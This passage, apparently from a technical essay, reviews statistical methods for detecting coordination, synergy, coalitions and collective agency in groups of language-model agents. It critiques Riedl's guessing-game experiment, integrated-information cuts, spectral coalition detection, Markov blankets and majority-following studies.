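Riedl's project page nevertheless describes both scores as significantly elevated under the theory-of-mind prompt. The technology news site The Decoder went further, writing in *A new information-theory framework reveals when multi-agent AI systems truly work* that only that prompt produced "real teamwork".

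The Decoder supports this with an agent's explanation that others might choose 4 or 5, and someone else 7 or 8, so it would stick with "the most efficient: 6". Binary search would also have given 6, the midpoint, without any thought about the other agents, though the explanation reads like a player coordinating with teammates.

### What the combined test rests on

By the practical criterion, about 3.5% of the 600 groups scored above their surrogates at the 5% level, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled all the p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

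Both figures can be correct. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so many moderately low values can lower the combined p-value as much as a few very low ones. Suppose 21 of 600 groups have p-values below 0.05, and four fifths of the rest have p-values between 0.05 and 0.5. If the values are spread evenly within these ranges, the combined p-value is less than one in 100 billion.

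Riedl's appendix suggests that something like this happened. Before he removed the time trends, more than three quarters of the groups scored above the median of their surrogates, compared with the half expected by chance. After he removed them, the median corrected score was only 0.07, and more than a quarter of the groups scored below zero. The combined result therefore reflects a small upward shift across most groups rather than strong coordination in a minority of them.

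Short games help explain why so few groups pass the significance test individually. A six-round game contains three blocks of two rounds, which can be arranged in only six ways. The real order is one of those six, so the p-value cannot fall much below 1/6, however well the group coordinates. About 23% of the games ended before the tenth round.

The share of groups with p-values below 5% is not very informative by itself. On the same test, it was 3.3% for groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, which is almost the same as for GPT-4.1. But the combined p-value for the Llama groups was 1, so most of their other p-values must have been high.

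Weak but widespread coordination would produce a small shift in most groups, and so would a slightly inadequate baseline. Choosing between these explanations requires identifying what the surrogates leave out.

### Agents that repeat themselves

Two agents that never interact can appear to have synergy just because each tends to repeat its own last choice. This could happen in Riedl's game, where every prompt shows the agent its own earlier guesses. Removing an agent's trend eliminates a constant preference for high or low guesses, but not a tendency to stay high for several rounds and then low for several more.

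None of Riedl's three replies to the concern that individual habits explain his results fully answers it. His block shuffles keep pairs of neighbouring rounds together, so they preserve part of each agent's persistence. But in the earlier example of agents that repeat themselves nine times in ten, most of the false synergy remained after subtracting the block-shuffle baseline. Swapping the agents' identities within each round preserves less of this persistence, because it breaks up each agent's sequence of guesses.

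The median corrected score is 0.11 when measured against a functional baseline of simulated agents that follow binary search exactly, so the shared search rule alone cannot explain the result. But the simulated agents all behave alike, so they do not reproduce the habits of individual agents.

A surrogate that combines agents from different groups would solve the problem. An analyst could take one agent from each of ten groups that had the same prompt and hidden number, and cut the records to equal length. If the real groups still scored higher than these combined groups, persistence could not explain the difference, though part of it might come from the feedback that agents in a real group share.

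Combining agents from different groups would preserve each agent's habits, and with 200 groups per prompt, Riedl may have enough data to do this. Time shifts would also preserve those habits, but many of the games are too short for them. Riedl reports neither test.

### Stability under the theory-of-mind prompt

The prompts differ most clearly in $I_3$. After correction, $I_3$ was near zero under the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive under the theory-of-mind prompt (p ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl and Rosas also divide $I_3$ by the entropy of the macro signal and call the result Total Stability. With two bins, that entropy is close to 1 bit, so the two measures are nearly the same, and the p-value for Total Stability is about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴.

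$G_3$, by contrast, was lower under the theory-of-mind prompt than under the plain one (p = 0.036) and close to zero, although about a fifth of all groups had a significant $G_3$. Under the theory-of-mind prompt, the best pair in a set of three agents therefore provided nearly all the information that the three together provided about the next error. These groups were predictable because of alignment between pairs of agents, or perhaps the behaviour of single agents, rather than a pattern that needed all three.

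This fits poorly with the claim that the prompt produced a higher-order collective. Riedl and Rosas hold that a group is emergent only if it has synergy about an outcome that matters for the task. By that standard, the theory-of-mind prompt moved the groups in the wrong direction on most of the tests, and what it increased looks more like redundancy. Riedl would answer that a good group needs both redundancy, to keep its members aligned on the goal, and synergy, to let them contribute different things. Whether this is right depends on the evidence about performance.

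Riedl and Rosas describe the effect as steering the system out of chaos into "a deep basin of attraction". A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a system settles into the same pattern, so a system in a deep one should recover from a disturbance. $I_3$ measures only how predictable the error is, not whether the group would recover. An experimenter could test for recovery by replacing one agent's guess for a single round and checking whether the group's error returns to its earlier course.

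A high $I_3$ can also be a bad sign. It was significant in 15.8% of the Llama 3.1 8B groups and in only 2% of the GPT-4.1 groups. Riedl attributes the Llama result to groups that were stuck swinging between guessing too high and too low, but he interprets the same measure as a sign of a shared goal in the GPT-4.1 groups. $I_3$ alone does not justify interpreting the two results differently, though other evidence may.

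The correction can also hide oscillation. If a group alternates perfectly between high and low, rearranging blocks of two rounds leaves the sequence unchanged. The surrogates then have the same $I_3$ as the real record, and the corrected value is zero. The near-zero values under the plain and persona prompts could therefore come from chaotic groups, as Riedl describes them, or from very regular ones.

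### Different roles

Riedl also tested whether agents within a group differed consistently, either in their average guess or in how their guesses changed over time. More groups had such differences with personas than without, and more still with the theory-of-mind instruction.

The choice of personas did not seem to matter. No particular persona predicted success, speed, synergy or redundancy, and groups with more varied biographies did no better than others. Riedl concludes that the agents need only some marker that sets them apart from one another.

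Agents can differ consistently without having divided the work. An agent whose biography describes a cautious person may guess low in any group. Even agents with identical prompts can develop lasting differences, because a random guess enters an agent's history and affects its later guesses. In Riedl's follow-up experiments with four other models, between 64% and 89% of the groups with the plain prompt had differentiated agents.

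Riedl considers a related concern, that the agents merely learn at different speeds. In about 32% of groups, agents differed significantly in how fast their guesses changed. He replies that the agents also differed in their average level, and that the signs of emergence remained after he removed each agent's trend. This is good evidence that differences in learning speed do not fully explain the results, but it does not show whether the agents adapted to one another.

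### Did the groups play better?

Success rates in the game did not differ significantly between the three prompts, even if the theory-of-mind prompt made GPT-4.1 groups more like teams.

Riedl then asked whether groups with more synergy or redundancy succeeded more often, regardless of their prompt. Neither predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). With this coefficient, each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27.

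Groups stop playing once they succeed, so failing groups have more rounds in which to develop patterns, and synergy could seem to cause failure. Riedl therefore measured both quantities over only the first ten rounds. This excluded the 23% of groups that had succeeded sooner. To compensate, he gave more weight to the remaining groups whose hidden numbers were similarly difficult.

The weighting works only if difficulty explains why some groups finished early. But a group may also finish early because it coordinated well, in which case the analysis leaves out the groups that matter most. I would treat the interaction as a reason to run another experiment, not as an established result.

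A further analysis estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by 3.4 percentage points by increasing synergy (95% interval from about 0 to 7, p = 0.053). Riedl calls this result marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. The estimate also depends on the assumption that nothing else affects both synergy and success. Randomizing the prompts, as Riedl did, doesn't guarantee this, because synergy itself can't be randomly assigned.

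### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with two Llama models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The last two columns give p-values for the corrected emergence scores under the theory-of-mind prompt.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, theory of mind | Emergence capacity | Practical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 14% | 5.5% | 0.061 | 0.068 |
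| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.200 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.003 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Personas alone gave the highest success rate in three of the four models, and in the fourth they were two points below the highest. Also asking agents to think about one another added little or nothing.

Most Llama 3.1 8B groups failed because they kept overcorrecting. Riedl suggests that the model is too weak to reason about other agents, and reports that groups did significantly worse with the theory-of-mind prompt than with the plain one (p = 0.007). That p-value seems to come from comparing the theory-of-mind prompt with the persona prompt instead. With 200 groups per prompt, success rates of 5.5% for theory of mind and 14% for personas give p = 0.007, while 5.5% and the plain prompt's 10.5% give about 0.10. So the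 theory-of-mind instruction probably hurt these groups relative to personas alone, but the evidence that it was worse than the plain prompt is weak.

Qwen3 failed differently, by reasoning in circles. An agent would get feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, note that no whole number lies between them, and start rereading the instructions. The feedback made sense only if the other agents had changed their guesses. The model's reasoning often included this explanation, and even described the group as oscillating, but the model failed to predict what the others would do. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". The loops continued even at a temperature of 1, where randomness might have been expected to break them.

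He reduced the problem by adding a line to the prompt instructing agents to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated their guess more than once. Qwen3 then produced the strongest emergence-capacity results of the four models, with p-values between 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ under all three prompts, while the other models' p-values were never below 0.003. The added line could account for some or all of this, because agents that repeat themselves can show synergy without interacting. A baseline made from agents in different groups would be especially useful here.

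The results for Gemini and Llama 3.1 70B do not have this problem, but they are less consistent. For Gemini, the practical criterion was significant under the persona and theory-of-mind prompts when Riedl tested the corrected scores, but not when he combined the individual p-values (p = 0.66). For Llama 3.1 70B, emergence capacity was significant only under the persona prompt.

### One game and few rounds

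Riedl lists several limits of the study. He tested only one task, and it suits his purpose unusually well because a group can rarely win unless its members guess differently. A team that writes software or checks a proof might succeed through one excellent member, or through several members who catch the same error, so the link between synergy and success could be quite different for those tasks.

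Short records also restrict the analysis to simple patterns. Emergence capacity covers only pairs of agents. Redundancy lowers the practical criterion, so a low score under the theory-of-mind prompt could mean either that the agents had little synergy or that redundancy concealed it.

Two bins describe a guess only coarsely, but Riedl repeated the main tests with three and still found support for emergence overall. He also varied the macro signal, the redundancy measure and the bias correction. These checks make it unlikely that the overall result depends on one arbitrary choice. They give weaker support to the claims about the theory-of-mind prompt, because that prompt's corrected emergence-capacity scores no longer tended to be above zero with three bins.

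All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. A newer model might use reasoning to escape the loops that Qwen3 got stuck in, or might find a rule for breaking the symmetry between identical agents. It might also solve the game in too few rounds to measure anything. Riedl and Rosas still rely on the 2025 runs in their 2026 paper.

There seems to be no independent replication of the experiment yet. Among the closest studies, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), the study of attention heads discussed earlier, decomposes information inside single models, and the language-model experiments in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) also use one model at a time rather than a group.

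## Finding which agents belong together

Riedl could score each group of ten agents as a unit because he had put the groups together himself. In a larger system, an observer may not know where one group ends and another begins. Total correlation doesn't show this, since a score of 40 bits among 1,200 agents could come from one group of 41 agents that all copy one another, or from twenty separate groups of three, each copying its own random bit.

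### The cut that loses least

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, includes a method of looking for boundaries. The observer divides a system in two and calculates how much information is lost by treating the two sides as unconnected. The observer repeats this for every possible division. The division that loses the least information is called the minimum information partition, and the amount it loses is the system's integrated information, Φ. *Information integration in large brain networks* (Toker and Sommer, 2019) compares this to judging a chain by its weakest link.

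In the simplest version, the loss is the mutual information between the two sides:

$$\Phi = \min_{S}\, I(X_S;X_{\bar S})$$

Here $S$ is any set of agents and $\bar S$ is all the other agents. This measure distinguishes some groups that O-information could not. In the earlier table of six agents, the three copying pairs and the four overlapping parity triples both had 3 bits of total correlation and an O-information of zero. A cut that leaves each copying pair whole loses no information, whereas every cut of the group with overlapping triples loses at least 1 bit.

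Other versions take time into account. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2017) compares several, including geometric integrated information, which measures the information lost when only the influence of one side's past on the other side's present is removed. For two copies of a language model that receive the same random prompt bit in each round, this loss is zero, because neither copy's last choice helps predict the other's next one. Common causes can still produce a false reading. If the prompt bit reaches one copy a round late, the loss is 0.32 bits, the same as the transfer entropy.

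The cut that loses the least information often isolates a single agent, because one agent usually has fewer links to the rest than half the group has to the other half. In *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2019) find that this cut always isolates one agent in their model of infinitely large, nearly uniform networks. Such a cut is little help in finding teams, so Toker and Sommer divide each cut's loss by the entropy of the less varied side and choose the cut with the smallest result. This favours balanced splits, sometimes without good reason. Suppose six agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, except that the number of 1s is always even. All 31 cuts then lose exactly 1 bit. Dividing by entropy makes the ten splits into groups of three tie for first place, though no three of these agents belong together more than any other three.

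The theory's rule for drawing a boundary around a group is to choose the subset with the largest Φ. In the three copying pairs, the whole group has a Φ of zero and each pair has 1 bit, so the boundaries fall around the pairs. The result can depend on how the observer treats the subset's surroundings. Integrated information theory replaces everything outside the subset with random noise. Aguilera and Di Paolo let it behave normally, because in their model the noise made integration appear to peak in the wrong places.

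### Using the cut without the theory of consciousness

According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, consciousness belongs to a definite set of units, the one that maximizes integrated information. Calculating the theory's measure, Φ, requires knowing how the system would respond if someone put it into each of its possible states. The measures above use only records of what the system actually did, so a high value would not show that a group is conscious even if the theory were true.

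Kitazono and colleagues point out that the minimum cut can be used on any network, including a multi-agent system, whatever one thinks about consciousness. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) applies a version of Φ to 256 simulated oscillators and finds that the measure peaks near a phase transition.

Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, applied another version of Φ to groups of four people working together. They recorded who was communicating at each moment and compared moments about two seconds apart, the delay at which average Φ was highest. Groups with higher Φ tended to have higher collective intelligence, a score based on their performance across varied tasks (r = 0.37). They acknowledge that a simpler measure might predict performance equally well.

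The cut itself matters in one study of animal groups. Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020), in *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis*, applied an earlier form of the theory to schools of two to five ayu, a small river fish. They interpret the cut in the larger schools as the division between a leader and the other fish. But to save computation, they considered only cuts that isolate one fish, so the analysis could not have divided a school of four into two pairs, even if the fish had swum that way.

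### Too many cuts to try

A group of $n$ agents can be cut in two in $2^{n-1} - 1$ ways, which gives 7 cuts for four agents, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. For 1,200 agents, the number has 361 digits. Kitazono and colleagues timed an exhaustive search on small networks and extrapolated that searching 100 units would take about $10^{25}$ seconds, or 370 quadrillion years. The full Φ of integrated information theory is even harder to compute. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* puts it at roughly $12^n$ calculations, which is 62 billion for ten units.

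For mutual information, the cut with the smallest loss can be found exactly without trying every cut. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) proves that the mutual information across a cut is submodular, which means that adding an agent to a small set raises the loss by at least as much as adding the same agent to a larger set that contains the small one. Queyranne's algorithm uses this property to find that cut, and the number of cuts it evaluates grows only with the cube of the group's size.

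Kitazono and colleagues tried the algorithm on measures that are not submodular. They estimate that, for one of these measures, it would take 197 seconds on 100 units. For geometric integrated information, the algorithm found the best cut in 97% of test networks made of two unconnected halves. In the other 3%, the value of Φ was nearly right, but the cut isolated a single unit instead of separating the halves. This error matters more for finding groups than for estimating Φ.

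A faster search still requires as much data, because the loss at each cut depends on the joint entropy of the whole group. Kitazono and colleagues assume that the variables are Gaussian, which makes this entropy easier to estimate. Toker and Sommer make the same assumption but shorten the search differently. They use correlations between pairs to pick candidate cuts, then calculate the loss at each and keep the best one. In networks of 14 to 16 simulated oscillators, where they could check the answer by exhaustive search, this method found the best cut.

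### Building a graph from hidden states

In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, published in May 2026, Berg, Schneider and Bailey use a similar shortcut to look for coalitions of AI agents, which they define as sets of agents whose hidden states depend more on one another than on those of other agents. Hidden states are the numbers that a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. They examine these rather than the agents' behaviour because agents can act alike without being connected, and may reorganize internally before their behaviour changes.

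One method records each agent's hidden states many times and sorts the activity of sampled neurons into eight bins. For each pair of agents, it estimates the mutual information between pairs of neurons, one from each agent, and averages the results. This average, $M_{ij}$, becomes the weight of the link between agents $i$ and $j$ in a graph.

The next step is to find where the graph is easiest to cut. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that lists each agent's total weight. The graph's Laplacian is $L = D - M$, and if we assign a number $v_i$ to each agent, then

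$$v^{\top} L\, v = \sum_{i<j} M_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This sum is small when strongly linked agents have similar numbers. Giving every agent the same number makes it zero, but that doesn't divide the group. The observer therefore requires the numbers to add up to zero and their squares to add up to one. The assignment with the smallest sum is then the Laplacian's second eigenvector, and that sum is the second eigenvalue. The cut separates agents with positive numbers from those with negative numbers.

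Take four agents, A, B, C and D, with a weight of 1 between A and B and between C and D, and 0.1 between every other pair. The second eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates the two pairs. Only the four weak links join agents with different numbers, and each contributes 0.1 × 1², so the second eigenvalue is 0.4. This is also the total weight that the split cuts, and it is much less than for any other split:

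| Split | Number of such splits | Weight cut |
|---|---|---|
| A and B from C and D | 1 | 0.4 |
| One agent from the other three | 4 | 1.2 |
| A and C from B and D, or A and D from B and C | 2 | 2.2 |

Berg and colleagues use a normalized Laplacian, which adjusts for how strongly each agent is linked to the others. Here each agent's links have a total weight of 1.2, so the second eigenvalue becomes 0.4/1.2 = 1/3 and the split stays the same. To find more than two coalitions, they repeat the procedure on each side of the split.

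They also calculate two summary numbers. One is the share of the total weight that crosses the cut, which is 0.4/2.4, or 17%, in the example. Bailey and Schneider (2026) introduced this number as $\Phi_{\text{spectral}}$ in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition* and stress that it does not estimate the Φ of integrated information theory. The other is $R$, the average weight within the two sides divided by the average weight between them, which is 10 in the example. A value of $R$ near 1 means that the split does not separate distinct groups.

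### Agents trained in groups

Berg and colleagues first tested the method on twelve small neural networks that each chose one of four actions. The agents formed three groups of four, each containing two pairs. In every episode, each group shared one random target and each pair shared another. An agent received a higher reward when more of its group chose the same action, and a bonus for matching its partner.

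After 20,000 episodes of training, the first cut separated one group from the other two in four of five runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run. In a longer version, two agents from different groups swapped places at episode 10,000. The average reward dipped and then returned to its earlier level. In all five runs, the links in the graph changed to match the new groups.

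Berg and colleagues conclude that the method can detect a reorganization that isn't visible in behaviour. But average reward is a poor summary of behaviour. A table of which agents chose the same action would probably have revealed the swap too, because the agents earned their rewards by matching their new groups.

A more serious problem with treating these results as evidence of coupling is that the agents have no memory and exchange no messages. If training pauses during the recording, each agent's hidden state depends only on its input, which consists of its fixed identity and the two targets, so all the true mutual information between agents comes from a common cause, the shared targets. Untrained agents with the same targets would probably show the same groups, and an observer could identify the groups from a log of the inputs without looking at any hidden states.

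### Agents that act alike without being coupled

As a control, Berg and colleagues separately trained twelve other agents, each to imitate one of three fixed rules, with four agents per rule. When given the same input, agents with the same rule chose the same action 98.4% of the time. The researchers then gave every agent its own random input and recorded the hidden states. $R$ was 1.01, and the cut did not isolate any of the three groups.

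Berg and colleagues compared the split based on hidden states with two standard clustering methods applied to the agents' actions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the three groups and 0 is the match expected by chance, both standard methods scored 1.00 and the split based on hidden states scored 0.22. They call the behavioural result a false positive because these agents had never interacted.

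This comparison changes both the quantity measured and the inputs, since the actions came from shared inputs and the hidden states came from independent ones. Agents without memory or messages must have independent hidden states when their inputs are independent, whatever they have learned, so the result was certain in advance apart from sampling error. When Berg and colleagues gave the control agents shared inputs, the hidden states fell into the same three groups as the actions.

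The graph of the agents trained in coalitions would also have been flat if each agent had received its own random targets. So the control shows that shared inputs can create false coalitions, but it does not show that one can tell coupled agents from similar ones by their hidden states. To test that, an experimenter would have to give the same inputs to some agents that exchange messages and some that do not, and measure both.

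### Four names in one language model

The remaining tests used one language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and treated four people's names in its prompt as the agents. In each condition, the researchers gave the model 200 short descriptions of who worked with whom and recorded its hidden states at the names Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. They shuffled which person had which role, and often which team came first, so that the split could not simply follow the names or their order. In the table, A to D stand for the roles.

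| Description | Split across five runs | R |
|---|---|---|
| A and B form one team, C and D another | By team in all five | 1.09 |
| All four form one team | Inconsistent | 1.00 |
| A works with B and C with D, no team names | By who works together in all five | 1.08 |
| All four work together, no team names | Inconsistent | 1.01 |
| The team names say A and B, but A works with C | By team name in all five | 1.15 |
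| A works with C, B and D work alone, no team names | A and C from B and D in all five | 1.19 |

When the descriptions reassigned people to new teams, the split matched the new teams in all five runs. As a baseline, Berg and colleagues added up the mutual information of all six pairs. In the last two rows of the table, the totals are similar (3.49 and 3.81) although the splits are different, so an observer could not have used the total to work out who was grouped with whom.

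These results concern how one model represents a description. Berg and colleagues say the results do not prove that a single model contains coalitions like those of interacting agents. The last row also shows a weakness of the method. B and D each worked alone, but the method put them together because it splits the agents into only two groups.

### When to conclude that there is no coalition

The second eigenvector splits any group in two, even one with no coalitions. Bailey and Schneider simulated 50 unconnected oscillators and still got a $\Phi_{\text{spectral}}$ well above zero, partly because they estimated it from only ten time steps at a time. When all the oscillators moved in perfect synchrony, the score kept fluctuating even though their behaviour didn't change. Every link was almost equally strong, so the choice of cut was arbitrary. With 50 equally linked agents, an even split cuts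 51% of the total weight, while a split that isolates one agent cuts 4%.

Berg and colleagues advise against interpreting a split when $R$ is close to 1, but they do not say how close. They interpret an $R$ of 1.09 in the language model as two teams and an $R$ of 1.01 in the control as no coalition. A fixed threshold would not work well, because sampling error adds to every link and pulls $R$ toward 1. With 150 episodes and eight bins, two unrelated neurons have about 0.24 bits of apparent mutual information, by the approximation given earlier. Adding this to every link in the four-agent example would lower $R$ from 10 to 3.7.

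A better test repeats the whole procedure on surrogate data, including the search for the best cut, because that search picks a split that makes $R$ look high even in a random graph. Surrogates that combine agents from different runs with the same inputs would also preserve the links that come from shared weights and prompts. If the real $R$ is no higher than in most of the surrogates, the observer has no evidence of a coalition.

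To show that no coalition exists, the observer would also have to show that the test could have found one, for example by adding an artificial coalition of known strength to the record and checking that the method recovers it. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to dependence between pairs. A parity triple has no links in the graph, so its members look like three unrelated agents. The method could likewise miss dependence between two agents if it appears only in combinations of several neurons.

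An outsider also cannot use the method on closed models, because their developers provide outputs but not hidden states. The developer could run the test or give an auditor access. Otherwise, the outsider would have to build the graph from actions or messages, which would reintroduce the ambiguity that Berg and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Boundaries that leak a little

All these methods start from a list of agents. Another proposal starts from unlabelled variables and searches for the agents themselves, using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside. It consists of sensory variables, $S$, through which the outside affects the inside, and active variables, $A$, through which the inside affects the outside. If $U$ is the internal state and $E$ is everything external, an approximate boundary satisfies

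$$I(U_{t+1};E_{t+1} \mid U_t,S_t,A_t) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number of bits. A thermostat is a simple example. Its thermometer is sensory and its heater switch is active. Once we know the thermometer reading, the switch position and the state of the thermostat's program, the program's next state provides no further information about the room.

A whole team can have a boundary of this kind. For example, several agents might receive all their requests through one inbox and send all their answers through one outbox. Their behavior may depend heavily on their client, so a cut through a graph of mutual information could leave the client and the team on the same side. A Markov blanket can still separate them, because it allows any amount of dependence that passes through the inbox and outbox.

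Real boundaries leak information, so the definition allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose a team member bypasses the inbox and copies a random outside bit in one round out of ten, and otherwise chooses 0 or 1 at random. The leak is 0.007 bits, so the boundary passes with a tolerance of 0.01 bits. But a hundred members who each did this with a different outside bit would leak 0.72 bits in total. The observer therefore has to consider the group's size when choosing the tolerance, and a different choice can change which groups count as agents.

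The search is also harder than for a two-way cut because each variable can have one of four roles, so 20 variables have about a trillion possible assignments. A practical program would first cluster variables by their mutual information and then test whether each cluster has a boundary. Clustering can merge things that respond to the same cause, such as a row of solar panels that all follow the sun, or separate agents that constantly use the same resource.

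Agents that move are difficult to delimit because their boundaries move with them. If the variables describe places, such as the contents of each square metre of a warehouse floor, a robot occupies different variables from one moment to the next, so no fixed set contains it. Software agents can also move between servers, start copies of themselves, or keep their memory in a file that others edit. The observer could use variables that stay with the agent, such as the robot's battery level, but would first need a way to recognize the same robot in different places.

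Agents also learn and change partners, so an observer can divide the record into short windows and look for boundaries in each. But a window short enough to catch a change may contain too few rounds for a reliable estimate, as Bailey and Schneider's unconnected oscillators showed.

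## Whether organization implies collective agency

A positive reading on one of these measures can tempt an observer into a short argument:

1. The group shows integrated structure.
2. Integrated structure is what makes a group a single agent.
3. Therefore the group is a single agent with goals of its own.

As described above, shared prompts, individual habits and short records can all make a group appear to have integrated structure when it does not. Even if an observer rules these out and the agents do depend on one another, the argument for collective agency still needs the claim that integrated structure makes a group an agent. The clearest evidence against that claim comes from an experiment in which agents influenced one another and reached complete agreement, although they had nothing to agree about.

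### Agreement without a purpose

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked groups of language-model agents to choose between two meaningless options, "k" and "z". *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

Half of the agents started with each option. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others currently supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice. Nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for doing so. In groups of 50, where each agent chose ten times on average, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

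To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the size of the majority. Let $m$ be the group's average opinion, counting each supporter of k as +1 and each supporter of z as −1. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing k was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\big]$$

The majority force $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so $m$ is 0.2. An agent with $\beta = 0$ chooses k half the time, one with $\beta = 1$ chooses it 60% of the time, and one with $\beta = 3$ chooses it 77% of the time.

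A group of $N$ agents quickly reaches full agreement only if the force $\beta$ is above about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. When everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. The threshold is the value of $\beta$ at which this happens about once in every $N$ choices. If $\beta$ is between 1 and the threshold, most agents agree but dissenters keep appearing. At $\beta = 1.5$, for example, about 93% of a large group ends up on the same side. If $\beta$ is below 1, no lasting majority forms.

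For most models, the majority force fell as the group grew, while the threshold rises with group size. Each of these models therefore has a limit beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely:

| Model | Approximate size limit (agents) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

All ten models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so these limits may not hold for current models. The evidence for the largest groups is also thin. For example, the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run.

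These groups can reach the maximum score on some measures of organization. If 50 agents all settle on k in half of the runs and on z in the other half, their final choices have a total correlation of 49 bits across runs, the maximum for 50 agents with two options. Yet the agents all do the same thing, so they have not divided any work, and they have no shared purpose for the choice to serve. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Öz points out that the experiment did not test whether agents can pursue a common goal or resist a mistaken majority.

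The formula for $P(m)$ also describes atoms in a simple model of a magnet, where each atom tends to point the same way as the rest. Strong dependence is therefore not enough to make a group an agent, since the atoms in a magnet can depend strongly on one another and a magnet is not an agent.

Synergy does not provide a goal any more than redundancy does. An encrypted letter and its key have pure synergy about the message, since neither reveals it alone, but the pair is not an agent. So the argument cannot be defended by pointing out that a magnet's atoms are redundant and that Riedl and Rosas require synergy for emergence.

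Groups with a purpose can also score zero, as the crew did that rehearsed pulling four levers to reset a machine. An observer would have to change the situation, for example by jamming one lever, and see whether the crew found another way to reset the machine.

### Predicting a group from a single goal

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (May 2026), call a group a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts what it does, even when someone changes the circumstances.

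Jørgensen and colleagues first define a single agent. A utility function scores outcomes by how desirable they are. A decision-maker in a system is an agent with that utility function if its policy gives the highest expected score whatever the rest of the system is like. Every decision-maker meets this definition if the utility function gives all outcomes the same score, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy also changes in response to some change elsewhere in the system.

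One approach compares a detailed model of all the members with a simple model that replaces the group with a single decision-maker. The simple model is valid if corresponding changes to the two models always lead to corresponding outcomes. On this approach, a group is a collective agent if a valid simple model exists and its decision-maker counts as an agent.

The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on accuracy. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the reward itself as its goal.

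Suppose the actor can press a left or right button, which turns a light red or green. The left button gives green 20% of the time and the right button 70% of the time. A reward follows a green light 90% of the time and a red light 10% of the time. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the left button and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for the right one, so the actor presses the right button. If an experimenter swaps the reward probabilities for red and green, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the left button.

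Each time, the critic and actor together do what a single agent seeking the reward would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so the pair is a collective agent with a goal that neither part has. However, the dependence between the two parts appears only when someone changes the environment. In a fixed environment, the critic always makes the same predictions and the actor always presses the same button, so every measure of dependence between them is zero.

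A shared goal does not guarantee collective agency. In one example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both, so treating the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction when they are stuck at 0.

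Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on how the two models correspond, a group is not a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere in the system. This rules out a magnet, whose atoms follow the same rule whatever the consequences. The majority-following agents might also have done so, but the experiment could not show this because their choices had no consequences. An experimenter could find out by rewarding the group for settling on k.

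Agency in this account can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels with a model that treats each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumes the changes have no effect.

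| How the country decides | Average error, country as one agent | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the citizens' total utility, with payments that make honesty pay | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Lets one randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

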